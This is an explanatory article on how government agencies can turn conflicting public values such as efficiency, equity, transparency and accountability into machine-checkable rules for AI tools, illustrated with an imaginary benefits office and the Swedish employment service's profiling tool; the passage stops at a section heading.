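# Turning conflicting public values into machine-checkable rules for government AI

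## Public values and what it means to check them by machine

Public values are the qualities that people expect of government and its decisions, such as efficiency, equity, transparency and accountability. The term comes from public administration, the academic study of how governments work, and it covers both what a government achieves and how it does so. For example, a tax office that opened private letters to collect all the tax it was owed would achieve its aim but violate people's privacy.

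An imaginary benefits office receives 10,000 applications a year. Its caseworkers don't have time to check each one in detail, so an AI tool flags doubtful applications for a caseworker to examine before the office pays. A flag may catch an error that would have cost public money, but it also delays money somebody needs for rent while the caseworker asks for another payslip. Scholars call this a value conflict because doing more for one public value means doing less for another.

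The office could rely partly on software to check whether the tool respects such values. A value-conformance check compares an AI system's decisions or records with rules that someone has derived from a public value, and returns a pass, a fail or a score. Most of the difficulty is in deriving the rules, because the values are vaguer than their names suggest.

### Public value and public values

The terms "public value" and "public values" have different origins, though they are easy to confuse. The singular comes from Mark Moore of Harvard's Kennedy School, who argued that a public manager's job is to create public value, much as a business manager's job is to create private value. In *Reflections on The Public Value Project*, Moore (2018) recalls framing the idea against a political mood that treated the state as the unproductive part of the economy. He liked the word "value" because it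 suggests money and a bottom line, but also that moral questions are at stake in what government does.

In a shop, customers decide what is valuable by choosing whether to buy. Moore objects to treating citizens as customers, since people who receive benefits usually do not pay for them, and many others deal with the state because it requires something of them. Taxes and legal authority belong to everyone collectively, so Moore holds that the public as a whole must judge how officials use them. A benefits office that surveyed its successful applicants and found them delighted would learn something about its service but little about its public value.

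Moore built the idea of public value into a planning tool he calls the strategic triangle. A manager uses it to test whether a proposal is valuable, whether it has legitimacy and political support, and whether the organisation can carry it out. Moore offers no general formula for value and doubts that a useful one exists, so people have to work out what is valuable in each case. This makes it hard to write public value down in advance as a rule.

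The plural term "public values" comes mainly from Barry Bozeman, an American scholar of public policy. Economists call it market failure when a market does not allocate goods efficiently. Bozeman's counterpart is public value failure, which occurs when neither the market nor the public sector provides the goods and services that a society's public values call for. Even an efficient market can fail in this sense, and Bozeman worked through the trade in human organs as an example. His signs of failure include a breakdown in the channels through which people voice their values, and the hoarding of benefits by one group. Bozeman and Johnson (2015), in *The Political Economy of Public Values*, proposed two more, which concern open public debate and the correction of structural inequalities in opportunity. Bozeman's theory is easier to adapt to machine checking than Moore's, because a list of failures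 can be turned into tests, whereas Moore's theory requires a manager to judge a whole situation.

In 2007, Bozeman and the Danish political scientist Torben Beck Jørgensen published an inventory of public values drawn from the research literature. It contained 72 values, according to Jensen, Schott and Steen in *Value Conflicts in Public Organizations* (2021). That number has limited authority because the search was narrow. Beck Jørgensen explains in *On the Study of Public Values* (2008) that the pair screened only Anglo-Saxon and Scandinavian work in political science, public administration and organisation theory. *Viešųjų vertybių inventorizacija*, a Lithuanian paper that starts from the inventory, dates that work to 1990–2003. The inventory therefore lists values that scholars from a handful of countries had written about by the early 2000s, which are not necessarily the values citizens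 hold.

The inventory groups values by relationship, such as the one between administrators and their political leaders or the one between administrators and citizens. Anderson's summary in *Framework 1*, a chapter of a management textbook, lists seven such groups, and the same word appears in more than one of them, alongside different values. The inventory does not rank the values by importance, and Jensen and colleagues note that no common scale exists for doing so.

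### What officials mean by the four values

Researchers sent a questionnaire about which values matter in public work to the heads of all types of public organisation in Denmark and received 1,985 answers, a response rate of a little under 60 per cent. The figures below, which Beck Jørgensen reports, are the percentages of respondents who called a value "basic" or "often very important" to their organisation's core work. Departments here are central administrative units in national and local government; agencies are bodies that deliver services, such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

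| Value in the questionnaire | All | Departments | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability towards society in general | 85 | 84 | 86 |
| Public insight (openness to the public) | 80 | 82 | 77 |
| Efficiency | 74 | 89 | 58 |
| Equal opportunity | 71 | 64 | 78 |

Efficiency is 31 points lower at the agency than at the department, while equal opportunity is 14 points higher. A ministry and the benefits office below it may therefore disagree about priorities even before AI is involved, and they may also disagree about what the terms for these values mean.

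**Efficiency** in the textbook sense is output for a given input, such as decisions per caseworker or cost per decision. It differs from effectiveness, which is whether the intended result comes about. For the benefits office, that means the right amount reaching the right people. Officials also use "efficiency" to mean savings to the budget. In *Value-Based Governance* (2025), Gjalt de Graaf describes Australia's Robodebt programme as a case in which efficiency and the fight against fraud displaced other values. The programme's main aim was to recover 1.7 billion Australian dollars in overpaid benefits over five years. The two meanings of efficiency can conflict. Our imaginary office would process applications most cheaply by flagging nobody, but it might save the budget most by flagging thousands and hiring staff to pursue them.

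**Equity** can mean that everyone gets the same treatment. De Graaf mentions an emergency shelter for 3,000 refugees in Nijmegen, where children could receive Sinterklaas presents only if they all got the same small, safe toy. Equity can also mean reasonableness, which is nearly the opposite. For example, an applicant who sent a form in late from a hospital bed should not lose a benefit that a careless applicant would lose. Anderson's summary of the inventory lists equal treatment under legality, and reasonableness and fairness under equity. Research on AI has added a concern with groups. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) treats non-discrimination as the requirement that people receive equitable treatment regardless of protected characteristics, and that historical data do not carry old inequalities into new decisions. This requirement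 does not settle which of several incompatible measures of equal treatment to use.

The term **transparency** is ambiguous about its audience. Rystrøm and colleagues reserve it for openness to the public, so that citizens and their representatives can inspect the logic behind decisions. They use "explainability" for the duty to give the affected person a reason he or she can understand and contest. Officials often call both transparency. The benefits office could publish its tool's entire source code without a flagged applicant learning what was wrong with the application. It could also send each applicant a careful letter but keep the overall pattern of flags hidden from everyone outside the office.

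**Accountability** has perhaps the widest range of meanings. Anderson's summary lists it twice, once with loyalty, as something administrators owe their leaders, and once with honesty and integrity, as a quality of good employees. The Danish managers rated accountability to society at large well above political loyalty, which got 71 per cent. In 2007 the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens proposed a narrower definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

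Bovens's version of accountability is better suited to machine checking than the others because its parts leave records. Software can search a file for the name of the official who answered for a decision, the date of an appeal and the outcome, but integrity as such leaves no record for it to find. The danger is that the office checks accountability in Bovens's sense and then claims to have shown it in the broader sense.

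### The conflicts that officials report

De Graaf compared five Dutch case studies, carried out between 2011 and 2020 in a municipality, a hospital, the police, top public administration and university teaching, to see which values conflict most often. In each, researchers looked for dilemmas, reasoning that people feel torn only between things that matter to them. In the police study, they interviewed officers and other staff. *Good governance*, which de Graaf and Paanakker published in 2015, combined a literature review with case studies of aldermen (the politicians who govern a Dutch municipality together with its mayor) and the most senior administrators. The four most common conflicts across the five cases were, in order, between efficiency and effectiveness, between effectiveness and transparency, between effectiveness and lawfulness, and between letting people participate and working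 efficiently.

To make sense of the conflicts, de Graaf sorts values by the kind of governance they belong to. Performing governance is about results, and its values are effectiveness and efficiency. Proper governance is about correct conduct, and its values are integrity, lawfulness and equality. Responsive governance is about the relation to the public, and its values are transparency, participation, legitimacy and accountability. The most frequent conflict, between efficiency and effectiveness, falls within performing governance. It arises when a service has used up its budget and must either do less or overspend. Each of the other three conflicts is between a performing value and one concerned with how government behaves.

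The conflicts people reported varied considerably by setting. Police officers reported clashes between two procedural values, lawfulness and transparency, which was unusual elsewhere. In the hospital, conflicts between efficiency and accountability were prominent. Of the 41 dilemmas that university teachers described, 35 involved quality versus efficiency, quality versus equity, or equality versus reasonableness, so equity does matter to people even though it is missing from the overall top four. Conflicts also vary with the stage of the work, as lawfulness tends to conflict with effectiveness while officials are drawing up a policy and with efficiency when they carry it out.

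This ranking may not carry over to a benefits office with an AI tool. De Graaf calls it a first impression, since all five cases come from one country and none is a welfare agency. Counting dilemmas also does not measure how much harm each does. De Graaf points out that people do not experience a decision as a dilemma when a standard rule settles it. A caseworker who once agonised over whether to question an applicant may therefore no longer see a dilemma when a tool does the initial screening. The conflict still affects the applicant, but an interviewer who asks the caseworker about dilemmas will hear less about it.

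### Why a single score will not settle it

If conflicting values share a scale, giving each one a weight and adding everything up can resolve the conflict. De Graaf, following the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin and others, holds that values often do not share a scale, and gives money and friendship as an example.

Two options are incommensurable when nothing settles that one is better than the other or that they are equally good. Suppose someone can work on Saturday for 300 euros or spend the day with an old friend, and cannot say that either is better. If the two were equally good, raising the pay to 310 euros would make work the better option, but often the person remains just as undecided. Incommensurability is more than incompatibility, which means only that the person cannot do both on the same Saturday. It also does not make choice impossible or arbitrary. The person may have a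 good reason to visit the friend, such as the friend having been ill, but that reason does not set an amount in euros that would decide the choice on the next free Saturday.

Some scholars disagree and judge government by one overriding value, such as impartiality. De Graaf replies that few people accept such accounts, which is a weak argument, and that officials plainly have regrets, which they would have no reason to feel if there were always one right answer. A defender of a single value could respond that one can regret the harm done by the right decision. This dispute may not need settling here, because the benefits office has a problem as long as nobody has agreed how many days of delay for an honest applicant are worth one euro of recovered overpayment. A check that returned a single weighted total would need such an exchange rate, and whoever set it would be deciding the matter for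 the public. Agencies also handle conflicts in other ways, such as assigning the values to different offices or deciding case by case, and each way needs a different kind of rule.

### From a value to an action

It takes several steps to get from a word like "transparency" to something software can do. The chain starts with values and norms. De Graaf defines values as qualities that people find good or desirable, and norms as rules that prescribe proper conduct. The remaining steps are measuring, comparing and responding. The example below applies the chain to the benefits office, using invented numbers.

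| Step | What it is | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A quality that people expect of government | Transparency towards the applicant |
| Norm | A rule of conduct that serves the value | Everyone whose application the tool flags gets a letter stating the reason within five working days |
| Indicator | A quantity that one can observe and take as a sign of how far the agency realises the value | The share of flagged applications with such a letter on file, dated in time |
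| Threshold | The level that the indicator has to reach | 98 per cent |
| Verdict | The result of comparing the two | Of 1,000 flagged applications, 960 have the letter: 96 per cent, a fail |
| Action | What the agency does about it | The office stops flagging until it has written to the other 40 people and found out what went wrong |

Software can do the middle steps well. Every night it can count the letters, compare 96 per cent with 98 and report the fail. People have to supply the rest, and each of their choices can lose some of the value. The norm covers the applicant but not the public. The indicator registers only that a letter exists, so 1,000 letters saying only that "irregularities" had come to light might all pass, unless someone also specifies what counts as a reason. Somebody picked the 98 per cent threshold, which does not follow from the idea of transparency, and it lets the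 office pass its own test while 20 people a year go without a timely explanation. If no one has the authority to stop the flagging, reporting a fail changes nothing for the 40 people who went without one this time.

### Which kind of AI the agency uses

How much of the chain software can cover also depends on the kind of AI it is checking. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, reports in *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* that 70 per cent of governments had used AI to improve internal processes by 2023, and 33 per cent to improve the design and implementation of policy. "AI" here covers very different systems. Rystrøm and colleagues divide it into five classes, separating them only where a technical difference changes what officials, auditors or citizens can do. Three broad kinds matter for the benefits office.

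Fixed rules are the oldest approach. A programmer writes that an applicant below a certain income receives a certain amount, and the same facts always produce the same answer. Rystrøm and colleagues call these hand-coded systems. A check can examine the rules and run them on made-up cases before they affect anyone. But a readable rule can still be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. It mentions neither sex nor children, but it may disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave. Finding this out requires data on the people the rule applies to, as well as the text of the rule.

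The office's flagging tool produces risk scores using a model that has learned patterns in past cases. Some such models are simple enough for a person to follow (glass-box systems) and some are not (black-box systems). A black box has no written rule to compare with the norm, so the check has to use results, such as how often the tool flags different groups and how often the caseworker then finds an error. It needs many cases before those figures are informative. The reasons in the letters also become less certain, because an explanation of a black-box score is usually an approximation that another program produces afterwards.

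The office might use a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to draft those letters. The model can word its letter for the same application differently on different days, and it can give a fluent reason that had no part in the score. Counting letters won't reveal these problems, so a person or a program has to read them. "Agentic" versions also carry out steps on their own, such as looking up a record or requesting a document, and the office has to log those steps so that they can be checked.

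Researchers often confuse these kinds of system. In a sample of recent, highly cited papers on AI in government, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31 per cent motivated the work with one kind of system and then studied another, and that 41 per cent drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. An agency could make the same mistake by buying a check proven to work on fixed eligibility rules and using it on a risk score.

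## Finding out whether values really conflict, and who may decide between them

An agency that thinks two of its values conflict may be mistaken. Its officials may mean different things by the same word, or a better tool might serve both values. Karl de Fine Licht (2025), in *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, sets out a procedure for telling such cases from real conflicts. The agency defines its terms, discards options that are clearly worse than others and looks for technical fixes. It then takes only the conflicts that remain to a fair process of discussion and decision. De Fine Licht, a philosopher at Chalmers University of Technology, illustrates the procedure with the Swedish employment service's tool for sorting jobseekers.

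### Defining the terms

The agency first defines each value and states how it will measure it. Suppose the benefits office's fraud team opposes transparency because it would help cheats avoid being flagged, while the complaints team wants more of it. If the fraud team means publishing the tool's code and the complaints team means giving applicants reasons, the office can give reasons without publishing the code, which removes most of the conflict.

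If a conflict remains, the agency asks what deeper values lie behind it. De Fine Licht separates derivative values, which matter because they serve something else, from fundamental ones, which matter in themselves. Explainability, for example, may matter mainly because it helps people to appeal. In that case, a less explainable tool may do little harm if a second caseworker re-examines every contested file from scratch. To identify the fundamental values, de Fine Licht considers what most people would endorse on reflection and what officials already have a duty to uphold. A Swedish government guide lists six values: democracy, legality, objectivity, free formation of opinion, respect, and efficiency and service.

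The line between fundamental and derivative values is not sharp. De Fine Licht counts transparency among the ordinary criteria for trustworthy AI, but treats the duty to justify high-stakes decisions to the public as fundamental. An agency could therefore make an inconvenient value easier to trade away by calling it derivative.

Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish between kinds of AI, and the agency also has to say which kind it means. "An AI tool" is too vague if one version can produce reasons for its output and another cannot.

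### Removing options that are clearly worse

Suppose the benefits office can run its flagging tool at four settings, with the invented results below. The false positive share is the percentage of everyone in a group whom the tool wrongly flags. At setting A, the tool might wrongly flag 5 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another, a gap of 3 points.

| Setting | Yearly saving (thousand euros) | Gap between groups in false positive share (points) | Decisions explained | Flags reviewed by a named official |
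|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 3.0 | 60% | 40% |
| B | 600 | 1.0 | 90% | 100% |
| C | 500 | 1.2 | 90% | 100% |
| D | 300 | 0.4 | 100% | 100% |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. B dominates C because it saves 100,000 euros more, has a smaller gap and ties on the other two counts. The office can therefore drop C without deciding how much any of the values matters. It can't drop A, B or D this way. A saves the most but does worst on everything else, D saves the least but does best or equal best on everything else, and B beats each of them on at least one count.

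This result depends on which columns the office included. If caseworkers resolved C's flags in five days and B's in twelve, adding a column for delay would put C back in consideration.

The next principle, supervaluation, comes from the philosophy of vagueness. The agency lists every reasonable way of making a vague term precise, and removes an option only if it is worse on all of them. "Explained" could mean that the office sent a letter or that the applicant understood it. Under both B and C, the office sends letters in 90 per cent of cases. If applicants understand 70 per cent of B's letters and 65 per cent of C's, B still dominates C on either reading. If they understand 80 per cent of C's, C is better on the second reading and the office has no grounds for removing it. Somebody still has to decide which readings are reasonable, and an odd enough reading could prevent the removal of almost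 any option.

Under maximality, which de Fine Licht takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a choice is rational if no other available option is better. The office therefore doesn't have to find the best option, which helps when options are incommensurable and none can be identified as best. Suppose everyone agrees that B is better than A overall, because 300,000 euros does not justify leaving 60 per cent of flags without a responsible official. A is then ruled out, even though nobody can rank B against D. Without such an agreement, maximality rules out only the options in this table that dominance has already ruled out.

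The office can also compare what it would gain by spending more. Moving from A to B costs 300,000 euros a year, cuts the gap by 2 points and greatly increases explanation and review. Moving from B to D costs another 300,000 euros, but cuts the gap by only 0.6 points and adds explanations for the last tenth of decisions. The second step looks like worse value, but the people affected by those decisions may disagree.

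### Trying technical fixes

Engineers should try to improve the remaining options before anyone debates them. If the office could use D's letters with setting B at no extra cost, B would explain every decision. D's only remaining advantage would be its smaller gap, so people would have much less to argue about.

Researchers have looked for such fixes mostly in the supposed conflict between accuracy and fairness. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) describes this trade-off as generally accepted, with exceptions. The reasoning is that if a developer has already made a model as accurate as possible, any change to make it fairer must reduce its accuracy.

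Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested this in four settings where a programme could reach only some of those who needed it:

- mental-health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in a Kansas county
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San José, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador
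- help for 1,000 teachers' funding appeals on an American crowdfunding site.

The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of those selected who really had the problem. For fairness, they compared recall between groups, the share of those with the problem whom the programme would reach. In the original models, recall in Kansas was 50 per cent higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among the Salvadoran students was as large as 250 per cent. The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off score, so that recall became equal while the total number selected stayed the same. When they tried these cut-offs on later data, precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any setting.

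Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is smaller when a programme has few places. When it can take only the highest-scoring people, many true cases fall just above and just below the cut-off, so replacing a few people from one group with people from another mostly swaps one true case for another. The researchers expected a larger trade-off where programmes have more places, or where the data predict one group much less well than another.

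Later work supports them only in part. In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) used six standard research datasets and varied the share of people selected from 1 to 100 per cent. The loss of precision from making selection fairer ranged from negligible to very large. On average across those levels, selecting equal shares of each group lowered precision by between 0.1 and 6.9 points, while equalising recall lowered it by at most 1.4 points. When few people were selected, the loss was small only if the model was good and there were many more true cases than places. The loss was greater when the groups' base rates (the share of each group that truly has the property) were further apart, and when the data on the disadvantaged group were less reliable.

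Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found almost no conflict between accuracy and fairness in American property tax. County assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and they tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much. Smith and colleagues used data on 26 million sales to test whether more accurate estimates would also reduce this unfairness. They first compared simple models with ones that had more information about each property. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties and improved together in 907 of them. The researchers then added neighbourhood census data to the counties' existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties and improved together in 229.

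The existing assessments were poor, which left much room for improvement. Smith and colleagues warn that agencies already close to the best achievable results may face a greater trade-off. Whether fairness and accuracy conflict can also depend on how fairness is defined. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated policing in Baltimore and found that fairness between neighbourhoods rose with accuracy, but fairness between racial groups was not correlated with it.

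So the benefits office should test for a conflict instead of assuming one. It could rerun its tool on last year's applications, with better data or different cut-offs, and see whether any setting dominates B. It can't assume that Rodolfa and colleagues' result applies, because they studied programmes that help the people selected, whereas a flag delays somebody's money. They note that false positives matter more when selection is a burden. Separate cut-offs for different groups may also raise legal problems, which they leave to later research.

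### The Swedish profiling tool

Employment services try to predict which jobseekers will be out of work for a long time so they can help them early. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) distinguishes three methods: a caseworker's judgement, fixed rules, and a statistical model that learns from past records. Many services are testing or already using algorithms for this, according to *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025).

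Sweden's tool, BÄR, is a statistical model that uses a neural network, a type of black-box model, to estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work. It sorts people into those who need little help, those who suit a support programme called Prepare and Match, and those who need more intensive help. Caseworkers formally make the decision, but the service tells them to follow the tool in most cases and gives them little room to override it.

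According to de Fine Licht, the neural network was 68 per cent accurate, compared with 66 per cent for a linear model and 57 per cent for a random baseline. The linear model adds up weighted factors, so a caseworker can see what counted. The neural network's two-point advantage over it means 2,000 more correct predictions for every 100,000 decisions, and the service makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. De Fine Licht also gives a figure of 10 per cent for caseworkers' own predictions of long-term unemployment. That is far below the random baseline, so it probably measures something different.

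The neural network was more accurate and the linear model was easier to explain, so neither dominated the other. Supervaluation didn't help choose between them, because the neural network was better on every reading of "accuracy" and the linear model was better on every reading of "legal justification", which Swedish law requires for decisions about individuals.

De Fine Licht then argues that maximality may favour the linear model, because the neural network does worse on legality and democracy without enough extra accuracy to make up for it. This goes further than the principle allows, because judging that two extra points of accuracy are not enough means weighing accuracy against legality, which the elimination principles were supposed to avoid. If everybody agreed on that judgement, the neural network could be eliminated, but de Fine Licht admits that the case is not clear-cut.

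The technical fixes were more decisive. The employment service first tried LIME, a program that estimates after the fact which factors drove a prediction. LIME could produce different explanations for the same prediction, and it always listed the length of unemployment first, although that factor's importance varied from case to case. The service then tested a model that combined a decision tree with six linear models. This model was still interpretable and reached 74 per cent.

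The 74 per cent model is more accurate than the neural network and easier to explain, so the apparent conflict between accuracy and explainability disappears. De Fine Licht says that the procedure might have led the service to this model, but he does not rule out the neural network. He mentions that neural networks could improve, and that simple models might not satisfy a government instruction to adopt AI. Neither is a convincing reason to give jobseekers a tool that is less accurate and harder to explain. If the instruction did require a neural network, the conflict would be between the instruction and the jobseekers' interests.

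Other questions stayed open. Groups such as immigrants and people with disabilities find work at different rates from other jobseekers, so no model can satisfy every measure of fairness at once, and the service had to choose between them. It also had to decide how freely caseworkers may override the tool, and what to do about groups for whom it is less accurate, such as young jobseekers. More engineering may help with the accuracy problem, but it will not settle the other two questions.

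### Settling the rest by fair procedure

For conflicts that remain, de Fine Licht sets six conditions on how the agency should decide. The right-hand column applies them to our benefits office.

| Condition | What it requires | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The agency publishes its decision and its reasons | The office publishes the whole table, including the settings it rejects |
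| Relevance | People argue from evidence and from reasons that others could accept | "A would help my department meet its target" does not count |
| Inclusion | Everyone with a stake takes part, including people whom officials rarely hear from | Applicants whom the tool wrongly flagged join caseworkers and taxpayers |
| Fair cooperation | Participants respect one another and can all follow the discussion | The office explains the tool in plain words and gives applicants an adviser |
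| Appeal and revision | People can challenge the decision, and the agency reconsiders it | The office reviews the setting every year and when new evidence appears |
| Enforcement | An oversight body makes the agency keep to the other conditions | An auditor can order the office to repeat a consultation that it rushed |

This relies on what the philosopher John Rawls called pure procedural justice, the idea that a fair process makes the result just if there is no independent standard for the right result. Discussion may not produce agreement, so the participants finish with a vote. Drawing lots between B and D would be quicker, but it would give the losing side no reason to accept the outcome.

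Participants would still need arguments. In *AI in Public Decision-Making*, de Fine Licht and Folland (2025) argue that when a harm and a benefit are equally large, the reason not to cause the harm is stronger than the reason to provide the benefit. They conclude that an agency should put avoiding the wrongful loss of benefits before small gains in efficiency. Someone at the benefits office might use this argument against A, but the table doesn't show how many people each setting wrongly flags in total. The gap between groups can't show this either, because a tool that wrongly flagged a fifth of both groups would have a gap of zero. The office may therefore need to return to the first step and add a column for the total.

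For Sweden, de Fine Licht proposes a committee of jobseekers, caseworkers, researchers, lawyers, unions and employers, with public hearings and published minutes. The service had nothing like this when it introduced the tool, so the proposal is untested. Including jobseekers may improve predictions as well as legitimacy. De Fine Licht cites the Danish employment service, which found that jobseekers' own estimates of how long they would be unemployed were the best predictor.

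Appeals can create unfairness. Smith and colleagues report that in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their tax assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Because appeals usually reduce the assessment, they can make a tax more accurate overall but less fair. A benefits office that corrected only contested flags would mostly help applicants with the time and confidence to complain, so it should also re-examine a sample of uncontested flags.

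### Who may choose

Even after a fair discussion, someone needs the authority to choose between B and D. The legislature has the strongest claim to that authority, because it represents everyone and its decisions bind the agency. It may already have decided part of the question. For example, if the law gives every applicant a right to an explanation, A and B are unlawful as they stand, whatever a committee prefers.

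But legislatures rarely decide how a tool should be configured. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives some reasons from the United States: Congress may lack the technical knowledge, the question may arise only after the law has passed, or Congress may be unable to pass a new law. Agencies then make the choice without clear authority.

Caputo, a legal scholar, separates routine decisions, such as whether a claimant meets the conditions for a benefit, from trade-offs on which people disagree even when they accept the same facts. He thinks AI could greatly improve the routine decisions, but that the trade-offs need democratic approval, which no technical system can supply. In our benefits office, checking a payslip against an application is routine, but choosing between B and D is a trade-off that affects thousands of later routine cases.

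A minister could choose, which would at least let voters hold someone responsible. The US Supreme Court moved in this direction in June 2026, when it ended a 90-year-old arrangement in *Trump v. Slaughter* under which Congress could protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo accepts that this makes it clearer who is responsible, but argues that the court's recent rulings sacrifice expertise. A minister who needs savings this year may also favour A more than its effects on applicants justify.

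The agency knows its tool and its cases best, but nobody elected its managers. De Fine Licht proposes that elected politicians and senior administrators set the policy after consulting the public, that department heads turn it into purchasing requirements and guidelines, and that frontline managers handle daily problems. For the benefits office, the minister might rule out A and state what matters most in choosing between B and D. The agency would then apply that policy and publish its reasons.

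The people affected know how a wrong flag harms them, but taxpayers also have a stake. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, discusses citizen assemblies that would draft the principles AI systems must follow. He argues that technical fixes alone cannot resolve conflicts such as fairness against efficiency. The property tax results suggest that this claim is too broad when the existing tool is poor, but it seems right about the choice between B and D.

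An agency could also ask the wider public. Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021), in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, ran an online experiment with 1,460 American adults in June 2019. Each person read about a local agency that used an algorithm, either to judge a child's risk of abuse or to help decide whether a defendant could go free before trial. Some participants read about no problem. Others read that the algorithm was biased, that officials could not tell how it reached its results, or that it reduced human contact. Participants then rated the agency's use of the algorithm on scales from −10 to 10. The table shows how the average rating for each problem differed from the average among people who read about no problem.

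| Problem described | Feelings about its use | Trust in its decisions | Expected quality of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| Lack of human contact | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.73 |

The effects of bias were about a third of a standard deviation, which is noticeable but not huge. Lack of human contact had a statistically significant effect only on feelings, at the usual 5 per cent level. Conservatives viewed the algorithms more favourably than liberals did, but both groups reacted to the problems in the same order.

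The participants came from an online marketplace whose workers tend to be younger and more liberal than Americans in general. The order may also depend on how serious each description made its problem sound. More importantly for the benefits office, nobody had to give anything up, so the experiment suggests that people mind bias more than secrecy but doesn't show whether they would pay 300,000 euros a year to move from B to D.

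### Values laundering

Suppose the company that sells the flagging tool delivers it at setting A, and nobody at the office looks at the alternatives. When applicants complain, the office replies that the algorithm selected their cases. Caputo calls it "values laundering" when software makes a choice between values look like a neutral technical result. The applicants can't find out who chose 900,000 euros over a smaller gap between groups.

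The vendor may be choosing between values without anyone realising it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes this point about language models, whose values come from the developer's training and design decisions. Users who treat the output as neutral information may adopt those values without noticing. The paper also warns that human review means little if the reviewer quickly approves whatever the machine suggests. B's 100 per cent review rate could therefore hide the vendor's influence instead of correcting it.

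According to *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023), people may leave a value out of a calculation through carelessness or on purpose, and finding out which takes evidence about the people who made the calculation. Caputo would therefore require agencies to record how they set the weights, the error rates they tolerate and the trade-offs between values. In the benefits office, the record would contain the four settings, the name of whoever chose B, and the reasons. Software could then check every night that the record exists and that the tool is still running at setting B, but not whether the reasons are good.

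Software may also make value choices easier to see. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) argues, in discussing the use of AI to design tax policy, that people must state their goals before a machine can pursue them, which opens the goals to public debate. A caseworker who picks out doubtful applications by instinct also trades money against fairness, but leaves no record of that trade-off for anyone to criticise. This is a good argument, but it only works if the agency tests the alternatives and lets outsiders see the results. De Fine Licht could question the Swedish employment service's choice of a neural network because the service had tested other models and their accuracy was known.

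## Ways of handling a conflict and the kind of rule each produces

The benefits office has dropped setting C but still has to choose between A, B and D. Its software will then need a rule that reflects the choice, such as a minimum for one value or a weighted total of all the values. The form of the rule depends on how the office handles the conflict, and agencies do this in various ways.

Thacher and Rein (2004) studied crime, retirement and refugee policy and found that agencies often handled conflicting values in one of three ways. Some gave each value to a different institution, some emphasised one value for a while and then another, and some compared each new problem with similar past cases. Researchers had previously assumed that officials either balanced the values or traded one off against another. Stewart (2006), in *Value Conflict and Policy Change*, added bias, incrementalism and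 hybridization. De Graaf calls all six "coping strategies" and mentions others, including minimum levels and passing the conflict up to a superior. De Graaf and Meijer (2019) point out in *Social Media and Value Conflicts* that none of the six requires the values to share a scale, so an agency can use them even when values are incommensurable.

### Adding the values up

The standard form of trade-off is cost-benefit analysis. An analyst puts a monetary value on each option's gains and losses, adds them up and recommends the option with the highest total. For example, a transport department deciding whether to rebuild a dangerous junction can put a price on the injuries that rebuilding would prevent and compare that with the cost of construction.

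De Graaf cites the economist Arthur Okun's 1975 work as a famous example of thinking in trade-offs. Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket, because some is spent on administration and some is lost when people work less. He asked readers how much leakage they would accept. Someone who would accept losing 20 cents of each euro but not 80 has roughly indicated how much money they would give up for equality.

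Putting a price on every value makes the trade-off explicit and allows any number of options to be ranked. However, people may not be able to price some of the values. The total is also the same whoever bears the loss, unless the analyst gives some people's losses more weight. The machine's rule is a weighted sum. The software multiplies each measure by a weight, adds the results and selects the setting with the highest total.

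### Setting minimums or favouring one value

An agency can instead set a floor, a minimum level of one value that it must meet no matter how much it could gain on other values. A railway, for example, can refuse to run any train that fails a safety inspection and then run the rest as punctually as possible. A floor protects a value from being outweighed, and software can check whether the floor is met with a single comparison. But a floor gives the agency no reason to do better than the minimum, and it doesn't help the agency choose between options that all meet the minimum.

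Bias means choosing one value at the expense of the others. De Graaf gives the example of Dutch bus lines and libraries that close when they have too few users, because financial viability counts for more than the purpose of the service. With bias, officials know what to do and citizens know what to expect. It also leaves less room for individual circumstances, sometimes with disastrous results, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where preventing fraud took priority over everything else.

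An agency can become biased toward some values without deciding to. According to Stewart, this bias often develops because performance measures reward one value, or because officials treat a conflict between values as a technical problem and lose sight of the values that are hard to express technically. A value-conformance check that covered only savings and speed could cause both problems.

New technology may make bias a more likely strategy for handling conflicts. De Graaf and Meijer studied how the Dutch police dealt with value conflicts that arose from social media, such as transparency against lawfulness. They expected the police to use flexible strategies because the conflicts kept changing, but bias was the most common strategy. This was one exploratory case study, so its findings may not apply to a benefits office.

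Software can encode a bias as a strict ranking of values. It compares the options on the most important value and uses the next value only to break a tie. In an extreme case, the rule contains only one value.

### Giving each value its own owner

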